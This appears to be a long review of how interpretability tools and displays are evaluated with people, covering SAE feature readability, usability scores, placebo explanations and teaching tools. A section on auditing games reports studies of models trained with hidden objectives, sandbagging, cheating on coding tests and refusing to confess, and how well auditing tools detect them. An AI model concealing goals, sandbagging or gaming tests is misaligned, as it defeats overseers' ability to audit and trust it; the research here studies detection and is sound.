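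To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the software had chosen them. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of 25 neurons, 82 per cent of 33 random directions in activation space, and only 14 per cent of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

The result for random directions is the most troubling, because nobody would claim that BERT assigns a concept to a direction picked by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the neighbourhood changes with the collection. Annotators' mistakes add to the effect.

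Some directions do have a meaning within one collection. For over a quarter of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in a collection as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A label that fits a neuron on one kind of text may therefore be useless on another.

The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their random directions also suggest a control for other displays, which is to apply the display to something that was not learned. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to turn directions in the attention weights into lists of words, and scored how coherent each list was. Most directions scored no better than random ones. The tuned lens gave higher scores than the logit lens,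 but it did so for randomly generated numbers as well, so comparing the two lenses without this control would have exaggerated the improvement. For image networks, *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes an untrained network as the same kind of control in its experiment with people.

### Clusters on a flat map

Two-dimensional maps can mislead because a plane cannot always preserve the distances between points in a higher-dimensional space. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, while 769 can in the 768-dimensional space of BERT's activations. If four activations are equally far apart, any flat map has to place some of them closer together than others, and the viewer will see a grouping that does not exist.

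A map can also hide a real division. Suppose the activations form two groups, like two stacked sheets of paper with a small gap between them. Principal component analysis keeps the directions that run along the sheets, so the gap disappears and the two groups appear as one cloud.

Newer methods such as UMAP are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. This distorts distances, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little. The user also chooses how many neighbours to count, and a low number can break an even cloud of points into clumps. Someone who sees a cluster should at least check whether it still appears under different settings.

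A better check is to test for the clusters in the original space. When Bolukbasi and colleagues mapped BERT's sentence activations with UMAP, the activations formed four clusters, one for each collection of texts. The researchers then trained a classifier with flat boundaries on the full activations. It told the collections apart with high accuracy, so the clusters were not just an artifact of the map. This check needs many points, preferably ones the classifier has not seen, because a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can separate almost any 769 points, however they are labelled. The researchers had more than 600,000 sentences. They also had labels for the groups in advance, which a researcher exploring an unfamiliar cluster of features would lack.

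### Can people read SAE features?

SAE features should be easier to read than BERT's neurons, and people seem to find them clearer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described what they thought a unit responded to and rated how interpretable it was from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE features 52.8. Features the researchers had found in circuits averaged 62.3 for one set of circuits and 81.5 for another, so features chosen for publication may well look clearer than typical ones. The paper notes that the choice of annotators certainly influenced the results.

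A rating records whether readers believe they see a pattern, and annotators examining BERT saw patterns in random directions. Ratings by a method's developers can also be biased. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors judged 30 random features per SAE using each feature's 20 strongest examples and some other data, and they warn that raters may be overconfident about features that have several meanings. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reduced this bias by recruiting 16 students without specialist knowledge, who answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether a feature was interpretable.

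Blind ratings are a partial remedy when comparing types of SAE. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged 150 features from one language model and 192 from another in random order, without knowing which type of SAE each came from. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters judged features from 81 SAEs of three types, using examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest. They found the three types about equally interpretable. Each type had its own technical advantages, but these apparently did little to make the features easier to interpret.

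The closest counterpart to the forced-choice experiments comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that do not, even if the person cannot put the difference into words. Their test works like an odd-one-out puzzle:

1. The software divides a feature's activations into ten bands by strength and picks one band at random.
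2. It takes four short texts from that band and highlights the tokens on which the feature is active.
3. It adds an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one, and highlights random tokens in it.
4. The judge has to find the intruder.

Human judges found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on 56 features from a small language model, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In the strongest bands, they found it 78 per cent of the time. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

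This is fairly good evidence that many SAE features follow patterns people can notice. However, the judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know a great deal about such features. A judge can also find the intruder with only a rough idea of what the feature represents. If a feature responds to nuclear weapons and the intruder is a recipe, a judge who thinks the feature is about war in general will find the intruder just as quickly. An intruder about tanks would distinguish the two interpretations, because it fits war in general but not nuclear weapons.

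In other tests, people or language models use an explanation to make predictions. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 predictions about 30 features of Gemma-2-2B, and their answers matched a language model's 97.3 per cent of the time. The paper presents this as confirmation that the language model can replace human judges, but the correlation between their scores was 0.74. If most of the texts did not activate the feature, the annotators and the model would both usually have answered "no", which would make a high match rate easy to reach.

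*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar experiment on images. Twenty-one people first worked out what two SAE features respond to, using five strong examples of each, and then predicted activations. They took 25 minutes on average for two features. The researchers removed participants whose explanations of both features were missing or very vague. Some were probably careless, but others may have tried and failed to understand the display, and leaving them out would make it look clearer than it was.

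### The tool builders' reply

Tool builders can accept most of this evidence and still release their tools if the display gives readers a way to notice their own mistakes. One remedy is to show weak and inactive examples next to the strongest. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw a single strongly activating photograph chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, while those who saw nine strong and nine weak ones chose correctly 91 per cent of the time. Three participants said the weak examples were important to their decisions.

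Weak examples probably help with language models too, because a feature's meaning can change with its strength. In a variant of the odd-one-out puzzle, Paulo and Belrose gave a language model five texts that all activated the same feature, four very strongly and one very weakly. The model picked out the weak one 51 per cent of the time. If the feature had meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have done little better than chance, which is 20 per cent. The dashboards of Kerrigan and colleagues let readers see such a change, as when the feature for nuclear weapons turned out to respond to conflict in general.

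Labels can prove less accurate when they are checked beyond a neuron's strongest examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid crowdworkers five cents for tasks of about 15 seconds to measure how closely written descriptions of image neurons match the neurons' activations. Its illustrations colour a description green, the best of three grades, if its correlation is at least 0.25. At 0.25, a description accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

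Builders can also use inactive examples to write better labels. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on vectors representing the abstracts of scientific papers. To label a feature, a language model compared the five abstracts that activated it most with some random ones that did not activate it, and looked for topics found only in the first group. A second model then used the label to predict whether the feature would be active on six new abstracts. The median correlation between its confidence and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, but 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. No people took part in this test, so it does not show that an astronomer would read the labels correctly.

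A second remedy is to let users enter their own text or images, as Neuronpedia does with text. This would expose the feather unit that *Don't trust your eyes* disguised, since anyone who gave it a photograph of a doughnut would see it stay inactive. Someone examining the BERT neuron could also try a question about a song and then a sentence from a novel. A tool could offer a few such inputs, taken from a different collection of texts, to users who would not think of them themselves.

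The third remedy is to let users change a feature as well as read its label, because even a label that predicts activations well doesn't show what the model uses the feature for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selected the SAE features that best predicted properties of texts, and found some with wrong automatic labels and others with no apparent connection to the property. Users of O'Neill and colleagues' search tool can strengthen or weaken a feature in a query and see which papers come up. This suits non-specialists, since an astronomer can judge those papers without knowing anything about SAEs. The result shows how the search responds to the feature, but not whether the feature's label is complete.

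Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and advise against relying on them in audits by people who did not train the network. They add that combining the visualisations with real examples may not be enough, since other researchers have shown that a developer can manipulate the examples too.

None of these remedies replaces testing with people, which is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars, or about 3.60 dollars per unit. At that rate, testing the 50 million explanations on Neuronpedia would cost nearly 180 million dollars. This is one reason why language models now do most of the scoring. Human tests are still worth running, because a sample of features is enough to show whether a type of display informs people. With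 ten participants, the original forced-choice experiment showed that plain photographs worked better than the pictures researchers had spent years refining.

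## How the usefulness of an interpretability tool is measured

People who disagree about interpretability tools often count different things as success. Those who want to open the tools to everyone count it as progress when a newcomer can make an attribution graph at all. Those who put researchers first look for discoveries and saved time. Supporters of explanations in words want readers to form correct beliefs, and people who test displays before trusting them want evidence that readers can predict the model's behaviour. The same tool can do well by one standard and badly by another. For instance, most people who valued SemanticLens's example images did not understand its slider.

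Some measures also require more of the user than others. Anyone can rate a tool after ten minutes, whether or not they learned anything from it. It is harder to answer questions about a display, harder still to predict what the model will do, and hardest to finish a piece of work that depends on having understood it. The resources the researcher needs increase in roughly the same order.

### Ratings

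The most common standard questionnaire for ease of use is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which both Kerrigan and colleagues and Lincroft and colleagues used for their tools. It consists of ten statements, and respondents mark each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the tool is easy to use. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that it is needlessly complex, so the scoring reverses them:

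points for an odd item = answer − 1

points for an even item = 5 − answer

SUS = 2.5 × sum of all points

Each item is worth up to 4 points, and the total, at most 40, is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score out of 100. Someone who answers 4 to every odd item and 2 to every even item gets 3 points on each, for a total of 30 and a score of 75. Someone who answers 5 to everything gets 20 points and a score of 50, so people who agree with every statement without reading it can't raise the average much. The score is not a percentage of users or tasks, so a 75 does not mean that three quarters of the users were satisfied or that they completed three quarters of their tasks.

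None of the ten statements concerns whether the user read the display correctly. A person who wrongly believes that SemanticLens's slider retrains the model may still rate it highly because it is easy to move. The score covers the tool as a whole, so a good search box can make up for a chart that nobody understands. Scores also depend on who answers. SAEfarer's average of 79 came from five doctoral students who already knew what an SAE was, and a group of journalists might have given it a much lower score.

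Low ratings are more informative than high ones. People stop using a tool they find tiresome, however accurate it is, and developers can use a poor rating for one page to locate a problem. The students who tested ELIA rated its heatmap lowest for ease of use, which was probably more useful to the developers than the praise for the other charts.

### Comprehension questions

Unlike ratings, questions with right and wrong answers can reveal a confident misreading, but it is hard to write ones that people can't answer just by looking at the screen. Suppose a developer shows newcomers the logit lens grid for the Eiffel Tower prompt and asks which word ranks first at layer 20 over "Tower". Anyone who can find the right cell will answer "France". If the developer instead asks whether the grid proves that the representation shown in that cell causes the model to say "Paris", the correct answer is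 no, but many of the same people would probably get it wrong. On a test that only asked them to find cells, these people would score nearly perfectly despite coming away with a false belief about the model.

This may partly explain the high scores in the ELIA study. A developer can guard against it by first testing the questions on a few people and replacing any questions that everyone answers correctly.

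### Predicting the model

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, which most later work on the subject has adopted.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the tool's intended users do their real task with it. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors who make diagnoses with a system's help, and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.

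A human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one, often with ordinary people as participants. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three such tasks. In a forced choice, participants pick one of two options. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the output to be different. The experiments with pairs of photographs are human-grounded evaluations.

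A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate something they expect to correlate with interpretability, such as how few features an SAE uses per token. Later papers use the term in different ways. *Explain To Decide* uses it for a formal stand-in for interpretability, whereas *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses it for checks of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. An explanation can pass one kind of check and fail the other. For example, a printout of every number in an activation is perfectly faithful to that activation but unreadable.

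Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the level of evaluation should match the claim. A company offering a tool to hospitals should test it with doctors, while someone proposing a better way to train SAEs can begin with calculations. Researchers have often broken this rule. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, those working on language models rarely tested their methods with real users on real tasks, because such tests take a long time and each covers only one application.

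Colin and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, carried out one of the largest tests of prediction, with 1,150 participants. They studied heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to an image classifier. Participants first saw pictures together with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then saw new pictures without heatmaps and had to predict what the classifier would answer. This is a demanding design, because a heatmap helps only if people learn something from it that they can apply to a picture they have not seen before. The score compares the groups:

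utility = accuracy of people who saw explanations / accuracy of people who saw none

For example, hypothetical scores of 75 per cent with the heatmaps and 60 per cent without them give a utility of 1.25. A utility of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference.

The experiment covered three situations in which someone might want an explanation: discovering that a classifier relies on a misleading cue, learning its strategy on a task that untrained people cannot do, and understanding its mistakes. The same type of heatmap helped much more in some of these situations than in others. Evidence that a display helps people find a misleading cue therefore does not show that it helps them understand errors, and a tool may need a separate test for each purpose its developer claims for it.

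### Four tasks for human evaluation

Colin and colleagues tested explanations of a classifier's decisions. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, propose a four-task protocol for displays of a model's internals.

1. **Prediction.** People see explanations of parts of a model and predict its behaviour on new inputs.
2. **Identification.** They see outputs that contain errors and try to name the cause, while the researcher records both accuracy and time.
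3. **Intervention.** They propose ways to fix the errors, and the researcher counts how many of the fixes work.
4. **Agreement.** Several people explain the same thing independently, for example by summarising the texts that activate an SAE feature, and the researcher measures how well their explanations match.

The first three tasks need a comparison with people who have no explanation. For prediction, the score is

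explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without)

This score is a difference, whereas Colin and colleagues use a ratio, so the invented result above would be 15 percentage points. The intervention score is also a difference, but it counts errors fixed instead of correct predictions.

The agreement task needs a different correction, because two people often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure that the survey suggests, allows for this:

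*κ* = (*p*_observed − *p*_chance) / (1 − *p*_chance)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two annotators each decide whether a feature is active on 100 texts. Each says yes to ten texts, and they give the same answer for 90 of the 100, but they both say yes to only five. Two people who each said yes to ten texts at random would agree on about 82 per cent. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The same correction would be useful for the high match rate in *C²R*, though it can't show that a shared answer is right.

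Barez and colleagues say that studies with people are expensive and that participants' expertise can distort the results, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, and vice versa. To mark answers in the identification task, researchers must also already know what caused the error, which is usually unknown for a real model. They can solve this by planting the fault themselves.

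### Placebo explanations

A group that sees no explanation may also be too weak a comparison. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some of their 796 participants a placebo instead. All participants saw bar charts for two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. Each bar was supposed to show how much a feature, such as the number of bedrooms, mattered, but in the placebo group the bars had random lengths. Participants had to pick the model that would be more accurate in the real world. One model had been trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the model trained there was the right choice.

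On one version of the data, people shown random charts as a placebo chose correctly 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. On a version with eight more features, they were right 60.2 per cent of the time, although their charts were still random. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants simply chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which the screen also showed. That method gave the right answer in six out of ten cases. Participants who saw charts from SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each feature contributed, scored 69.5 per cent on the same data. This is almost 20 points better than guessing but only about nine points better than the placebo. Charts from ridge regression, a simple kind of model, did worse than the placebo, at 46.7 per cent.

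Dinu and colleagues also question whether prediction is the right thing to measure. Earlier research had found that people predict a model's output better when the model uses fewer features. In Dinu and colleagues' experiment, the number of features on the chart made no detectable difference to whether people picked the more accurate model. This is a reason not to assume that someone who can predict a model's output can also judge whether the model is good enough to use. Prediction can still be a reasonable test, since an auditor may need to do both.

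### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group, not told what the fault is, tries to find it with a set of tools. The game is close to real work but has a correct answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. Three of the teams found the objective. In another game that year, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose in tests of ability. Auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not identify the ones that were sandbagging.

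These games show that people can find a hidden objective with the tools available, but four teams are too few to establish which tool was responsible. The game is also hard to repeat, because anyone who has been told the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each audit with no memory of the previous ones.

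Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests, and a third becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess to their behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

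An audit runs as follows:

1. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one additional tool.
2. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens.
3. It submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. Another language model decides whether any of the ten is right.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool. Some tools use only text. With prefilling, the auditing agent writes the first words of the audited model's reply. With user sampling, the audited model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and with text completion it continues a piece of text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also has an assisted version, where a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once. Other tools read or change activations. These include SAE features, the logit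 lens, steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
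| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use activations helped in only one of the four groups of models. In that group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent, and with the stronger training against confession these tools made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. SAEs and the logit lens, the two displays non-specialists are most likely to see on a public website, brought little benefit in any group.

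### Good evidence that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues checked each tool by itself before the full audits. In one check, a language model read the tool's output and guessed the behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well in these checks often did not make the agent more successful, for three reasons.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. The agent never tried unassisted text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have produced anyway.

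Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely reported faults, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that had read the summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

In the most interesting failures, the agent had the right evidence but did not know how to interpret it. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who knows about the cheating will see the connection immediately, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried a problem that had no honest solution. This is a problem for any demonstration in which a developer explains a feature,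 because the developer, unlike future users, knows what to look for.

The SAE helped in one case, a model biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered the bias in one of 16 audits without the SAE and in eight with it. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had led the agent to ask about particular laws. But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits of this model with activation oracles, and in 15 with assisted prefilling. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, so tuning may explain some of the benefit of activation-based tools on models with that training.

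These results do not show that displays of a model's internals are useless to auditors. The agent received SAE features for 50 fixed prompts and could not enter its own text, which is what makes a Neuronpedia dashboard useful for testing a hunch. The SAE had also been made for the original Llama model, so it may have lacked a feature for what the model learned afterwards. Assisted text completion had an advantage that it would probably lack in practice. It succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits of models trained on documents, presumably because a model trained on thousands of reports about its own fault will write another when asked to continue a text. Few real faults arise this way. With the hardest models to audit, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

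The scoring is also lenient. One correct guess out of ten counts as a success, with no penalty for the wrong ones, but that error rate would be unacceptable in a human auditor. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the difference between assisted and unassisted tools to shrink as agents improve. Their explanations for the failures seem likely to apply to people, who can also ignore a tool, trust it too much or misunderstand a label, but only audits with people can confirm this.

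### Few users and large claims

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on interactive visualisations meant to help experts understand and improve machine learning models. All 52 supported their claims with case studies, in which someone uses the tool and reports what they noticed. About 65 per cent also reported users' opinions, but only eight measured how well people performed with the tool.

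The experts in these studies were few and often close to the designers. Studies of what users needed had between 2 and 20 participants, and in three papers the authors served as the experts. The designers of one tool met regularly for a year with six deep learning specialists, three of whom became co-authors. Several teams had the same people advise on the design and then evaluate the result. Half of the papers report consulting machine learning experts about what was needed, but fewer than one in ten report consulting both them and experts in the field where the model would be used.

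Subramonyam and Hullman object mainly to what the papers claimed on this basis. Many stated that human knowledge improves machine learning, but only 19 of the 52 described or measured what happened to a model after somebody acted on an insight. Many also used well-known datasets, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, and counted it as a success when the tool displayed a pattern that researchers already knew. This shows that the tool can display the pattern, but not that a user who had never heard of the pattern would find it. AuditBench's agent failed at much the same point. One paper's tool was meant for someone "not conversant with complex modeling techniques" but required the user to interpret residuals and parameter weights.

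The survey's counts do not describe all research on visualisation, because Subramonyam and Hullman chose only papers that promised to change some part of a model or its training. They also divided the papers between them, and a single reader made most of the judgements about whether a claim went too far. The papers date from 2022 or earlier, but the evidence for newer tools for SAE features, such as ConceptViz and SAE Semantic Explorer, has much the same weaknesses as theirs.

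Designers can reply that they have little choice. Few people in the world can judge a tool for SAE features, and most of them are busy. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) names the difficulty of finding the intended users as the main reason why researchers turn to simplified tasks in the first place. Small studies are also good at finding faults. If a problem affects one user in three, the chance that at least one of five participants runs into it is

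1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

Watching people use a tool also reveals problems that no one thought to cover in a questionnaire. For example, a survey about SemanticLens is unlikely to have included a question about whether the slider changes the model's weights.

This is a good defence of using small studies to improve a tool, and Subramonyam and Hullman accept it. They write that many of the papers resemble design studies, in which researchers build something for a particular group of experts and report what they learned, and that it may be too early to expect such results to hold elsewhere. But the defence does not extend to the claim that a tool makes its users better at their work. Five participants can show that a chart is confusing, but researchers have to observe experts working with and without the tool to find out whether it helps them do better.

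Subramonyam and Hullman ask designers to publish more of what they already know: how long users needed to learn the tool, where users became confused or failed, and how the model performed before and after a change. They would also like to know how long it took to find the examples in each paper, since a discovery that took an afternoon suggests a more useful tool than one that took three months. Only one of the 52 papers mentioned that its authors had explored many analyses before choosing which to publish.

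## Whether non-specialists learn from working with model internals

Builders of interpretability tools rarely measure what their users know afterwards. The 18 students who tried ELIA answered almost every question correctly, but Eidt and Feldhus had no comparison group. Three other teams have recently run studies of non-specialists with a comparison group, testing a diagram of a language model's architecture, a set of interactive articles, and a tool for patching activations.

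### Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer is a free web page about the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It runs GPT-2 in the visitor's browser. Visitors type the start of a sentence and watch the model split the text into tokens, pass the tokens' vectors through its layers and choose the next token. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 490,000 users in over 200 countries.

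The page opens with an overview in which coloured bands run from the input text to the predicted token, widening where the vectors get longer. Because GPT-2 repeats the same structure in every layer, the page shows only one layer and one attention head at a time. Clicking on a component opens its calculations step by step while the rest of the diagram fades. Learners can therefore see what a multiplication is for before they see how it works, and they can skip the mathematics.

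The last step in the diagram, the choice of the next token, is the easiest to experiment with. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and the page turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which people often describe as a chatbot's creativity. A slider lets learners see that the temperature only changes how equal the words' probabilities are. In one example, "visualize" has a probability of 73 per cent at a low temperature and 22 per cent at a high one, where four other words are nearly as likely.

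Cho and colleagues first compared the tool with a blog post in a test with 145 people. Seventy-four per cent preferred the tool, but some did not know what to look at first. The team then added a card in the corner of the screen that leads learners through the concepts in 20 steps and highlights the relevant part of the diagram.

For the main study, Cho and colleagues recruited people who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it, and randomly assigned them to use Transformer Explainer, read a popular blog post about GPT-2 or watch a popular video series on transformers. Participants had up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The final sample was 90 people, 30 in each group. Transformer Explainer users got 73.3 per cent of the answers right, significantly more than the blog readers and the video viewers (*p* = 0.021 for each comparison).

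People who used the interactive tool had the clearest advantage over the video group on the model's overall structure, and over the blog group on how the model picks a token. Both topics have many elements that users can click on and change. Scores were comparatively low on the multilayer perceptron, the only topic without its own interactive elements. This pattern suggests that interaction helped, although the perceptron question may simply have been harder.

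The statistical evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for Transformer Explainer. Two-sided tests would roughly double the *p*-values to 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly to ensure that the rest had paid attention to the material. If this removed more weak learners from one group than another, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

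People in the video group rated their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer users did, but they knew less. One rated theirs 4 out of 5 but admitted forgetting the details by the time of the quiz. Cho and colleagues suspect that the video group had an illusion of understanding, which a smooth narrative can create. They think experimenting with the model may have helped the Transformer Explainer users notice gaps in their knowledge.

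The quiz covered architecture, such as what an attention head does. Someone could answer every question correctly and still misread a feature dashboard, because they could know the parts of a model without knowing what a particular activation shows.

### Interactive articles

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the three studies, tested interactive articles on four topics: fairness, diversity, the way datasets reflect their makers' assumptions, and language models. Each of the 605 participants was assigned one topic and either used the interactive article, read the same content as a PDF, or received no tutorial. The article on language models was Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, where readers can hide a word in a sentence, see how BERT would fill the gap, and then change the words around it.

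Participants answered two questions about a real AI incident beforehand and two about a different incident afterwards. Users of the interactive articles improved significantly on three topics: datasets (from an average of 53 to 67 per cent), diversity (from 69 to 81 per cent) and fairness. Scores on the topic of language models fell in all three groups.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. This can't be the whole explanation, since scores also fell among people who had received no tutorial. A change in the questions may explain the drop. Before using the article on language models, participants answered questions about a program that summarised scientific papers. Afterwards, they answered questions about a lawyer who drafts a court document with ChatGPT. If the second set was harder, scores would have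 fallen whatever people had read. The questions may also have failed to test what the article teaches, since neither incident has much to do with how BERT fills a gap in a sentence.

Because the questions changed, the gains on the other topics are also uncertain. On the topic of datasets, people without a tutorial improved from 46 to 58 per cent. Across all topics, after adjusting for earlier scores, PDF readers scored about 1 percentage point lower than users of the interactive articles, and people without a tutorial about 4 points lower, but neither difference was significant. Users of the interactive articles clearly outperformed people without a tutorial only on questions about topics the users had not studied, and on those questions they had no significant advantage over PDF readers.

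The participants who used the interactive article on language models felt they had learned something, even though their scores fell. Their average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5.

Evidence on other teaching tools is thinner. *AnimatedLLM* (2026), which describes a website that animates how language models process text, reports generally positive feedback from secondary school students at outreach events. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a tool that students in an introductory computing course used to train a small language model, and analyses how their explanations of such models changed. None of these tools lets learners change an activation inside a model and see the effect on its answer.

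### Thirteen philosophy students

PatchLens, the tool from the Eiffel Tower example, was built for that purpose. Lincroft and colleagues began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students followed a tutorial on the logit lens in a notebook, a document that combines text with Python code, and then investigated a question of their own on Llama-3.1-8B.

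Nine of the ten students who finished found something that looked interesting. One of them wondered whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". There, "steward" ranked high several times before the model ended on "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". The student was unsure how to generalise from this result to the model as a whole, which would have required testing many more professions and some prompts where no stereotype was likely.

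The notebook showed the results as a heatmap, and ten of the 13 students had little or no experience with heatmaps. They struggled to connect the coloured cells with the activations passing through the model, and several asked for a more direct view of how each token changes from layer to layer. The code was also an obstacle because even a simple question required several Python commands.

Lincroft and colleagues concluded that designing an experiment was harder for the students than understanding the logit lens. The method works best when the prompt has one predictable next token, which rules out most ordinary text. A prompt that stops at the end of a sentence produces a punctuation mark, and an extra space at the end can change the prediction. One student wanted to see how the model finds a rhyme, but the model responded to the first prompt with a common word that did not rhyme. Another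 student produced so many variations that they had no time to look at all the graphs.

Many students were also surprised that the model predicts a token at every input position, and an unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session. Several doubted that the method applied to their questions, because the workshop used a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer like an assistant.

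After the workshop, some students felt better able to explain how language models write, and others felt less able. Those whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. This is plausible, but the workshop included no test of knowledge, so some of these students may have been confused instead.

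Several students said without prompting that they wanted to know whether the model used what the logit lens displayed, so PatchLens also offers activation patching.

### Choosing what to reveal

No display can show everything inside a model, so designers have to choose what to show. Lincroft and colleagues base their choices on seamful design, an approach that began with everyday computing. A seam is a noticeable boundary between parts of a system, and most products are designed to hide these boundaries. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) gives the example of a map of WiFi coverage in a home, which shows people the weak spots so they can decide where to put a desk.

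*Sensible AI* (2022) argues that interpretability tools that are too smooth encourage people to accept a model's output without thinking. It suggests that a system proposing a diagnosis could also prompt the doctor to look at similar cases with different diagnoses. But added detail can distract people, so *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) recommends revealing what helps users understand the system and hiding what does not.

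A chat window doesn't show that the model makes a prediction at every position and runs again for each new token. PatchLens shows this, along with the words that the logit lens finds in each layer. It hides the vectors and attention heads, and uses little technical vocabulary beyond "token" and "next-token prediction". Lincroft and colleagues follow an older rule for such choices: people who are supposed to understand or change a mechanism need a representation that is robust, simple and easy to manipulate.

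### Words that users can drag

Lincroft and colleagues drew on the workshop, earlier research and the techniques themselves to identify five challenges, and set a design goal for each.

| Challenge for non-specialists | Design goal | How PatchLens meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are unreadable, and the usual charts assume experience | Show activations as words, at their place in the model | A grid of tokens that also serves as the control |
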